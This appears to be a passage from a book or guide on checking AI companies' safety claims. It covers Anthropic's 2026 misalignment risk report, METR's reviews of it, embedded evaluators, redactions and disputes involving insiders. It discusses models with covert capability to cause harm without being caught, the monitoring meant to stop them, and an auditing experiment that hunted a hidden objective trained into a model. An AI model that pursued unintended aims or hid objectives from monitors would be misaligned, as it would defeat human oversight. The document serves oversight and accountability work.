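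Some commitments concern dangers that outsiders can't measure from a website. Anthropic has promised to assess whether its models could cause a catastrophe and to publish its reasoning. One danger is misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic rated this risk as "low", up from "very low" in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses misalignment by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It also argues that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

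The nonprofit METR reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

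The grounds for agreement matter as much as the agreement, as a simplified calculation with invented numbers shows:

risk = chance of misalignment × chance that the model can do serious harm × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempts serious harm, a 1% chance that it is able to do it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it. The risk is 0.05%, which is low even though the safeguards are weak. If a later model can do serious harm in half its attempts and nothing else changes, the risk rises fiftyfold to 2.5%. If the risk is low mainly because the model's ability is limited, the finding becomes out of date as models improve. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not learn this.

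Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could test whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, but not whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

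METR has questioned Anthropic's argument more than once without calling the risk high. In May, METR found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of a "very low" risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that this risk had been low in mid-July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

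For the November review, METR had a private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the private and public versions. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement wasn't false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it didn't tell readers how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was about it.

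### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their companies in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company gave them equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In mid-November, OpenAI described its arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

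| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR; also SecureBio and Accenture | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Like an employee's for METR, less for the others | Within a scope agreed with each evaluator |
| Publication | No veto over METR; more limited rights for the others | Evaluators publish independently |
| Company's control over the text | Can require redactions | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

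OpenAI has more evaluators under this kind of agreement, but a scope agreed in advance can exclude the most awkward question, as it did in the Hugging Face investigation. METR's access at Anthropic seems broader. A right to ask the company to delay a release may also matter more than it seems, because a warning about a model is much less useful after release.

Redactions can remove much of the evidence that access provides. Anthropic described its redaction rights as narrow, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company could redact any non-public information and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up their work. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about the risk. It could also say where Anthropic had redacted material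 and whether a finding depended heavily on what was missing, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. An earlier review, based on much less access, was published intact even though Anthropic could have vetoed it.

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff for the job and too many personal connections with the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw from the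 audit.

Gyges was writing in September, before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto addresses part of the criticism. The company also says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. But the objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic could decline to renew the arrangement if METR published something very damaging, and METR would know this while writing. METR's blunt verdict on the August report is some evidence that such pressure hasn't silenced it so far.

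Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who have a lot of access, with a larger number of outside auditors, who are more independent but see less. They cite an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send the model questions did not. A company could reduce this problem by having both kinds of auditor. For example, the embedded team could publish its test procedure, and outsiders could repeat as much of it as their access allowed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

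### Insiders as sources

Employees can often say whether a company followed its policy, which is the hardest thing for outsiders to find out. A tester at Ruth's vendor might know that a manager cancelled the bias tests for version 4.2 to meet a deadline. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the tester doesn't have to agree on a scope with anyone, and may have been present when the manager decided.

An insider's account is still an allegation. A tester who reports a cancelled test may not have seen the test that replaced it, or may have quarrelled with the manager. An investigator would ask for the message cancelling the test, compare its date with the release date, and look for a second witness who had no part in the quarrel. Confidentiality agreements can make it risky for employees to hand over such documents, and companies have legitimate secrets to protect.

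A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has dismissed staff for breaching confidence or for speaking up. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

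The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Each side could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who share good news. To find out, an investigator would need the policy, the messages to METR, and any instructions from managers about what the researchers could discuss. Knowing what happened to other employees who had shared similar information would also help. Comparing the cases is a version of the but-for test, because it helps the investigator judge whether OpenAI would have dismissed the three if the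 information had not concerned safety.

OpenAI holds most of these records. METR presumably has its side of the correspondence, which OpenAI can't alter, though METR may have agreed to keep it confidential. OpenAI's dismissal of the researchers and its stated reason are established, but whether that reason was the real one will remain unclear until someone independent examines the evidence. Even proof of retaliation would not show that the researchers were right about the risks.

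A written policy can't show whether employees feel safe to speak. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable scores, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticising the company.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of the largest AI developers who report a serious danger to public safety or a violation of the law. It covers reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, even when the evaluator works in the company's offices.
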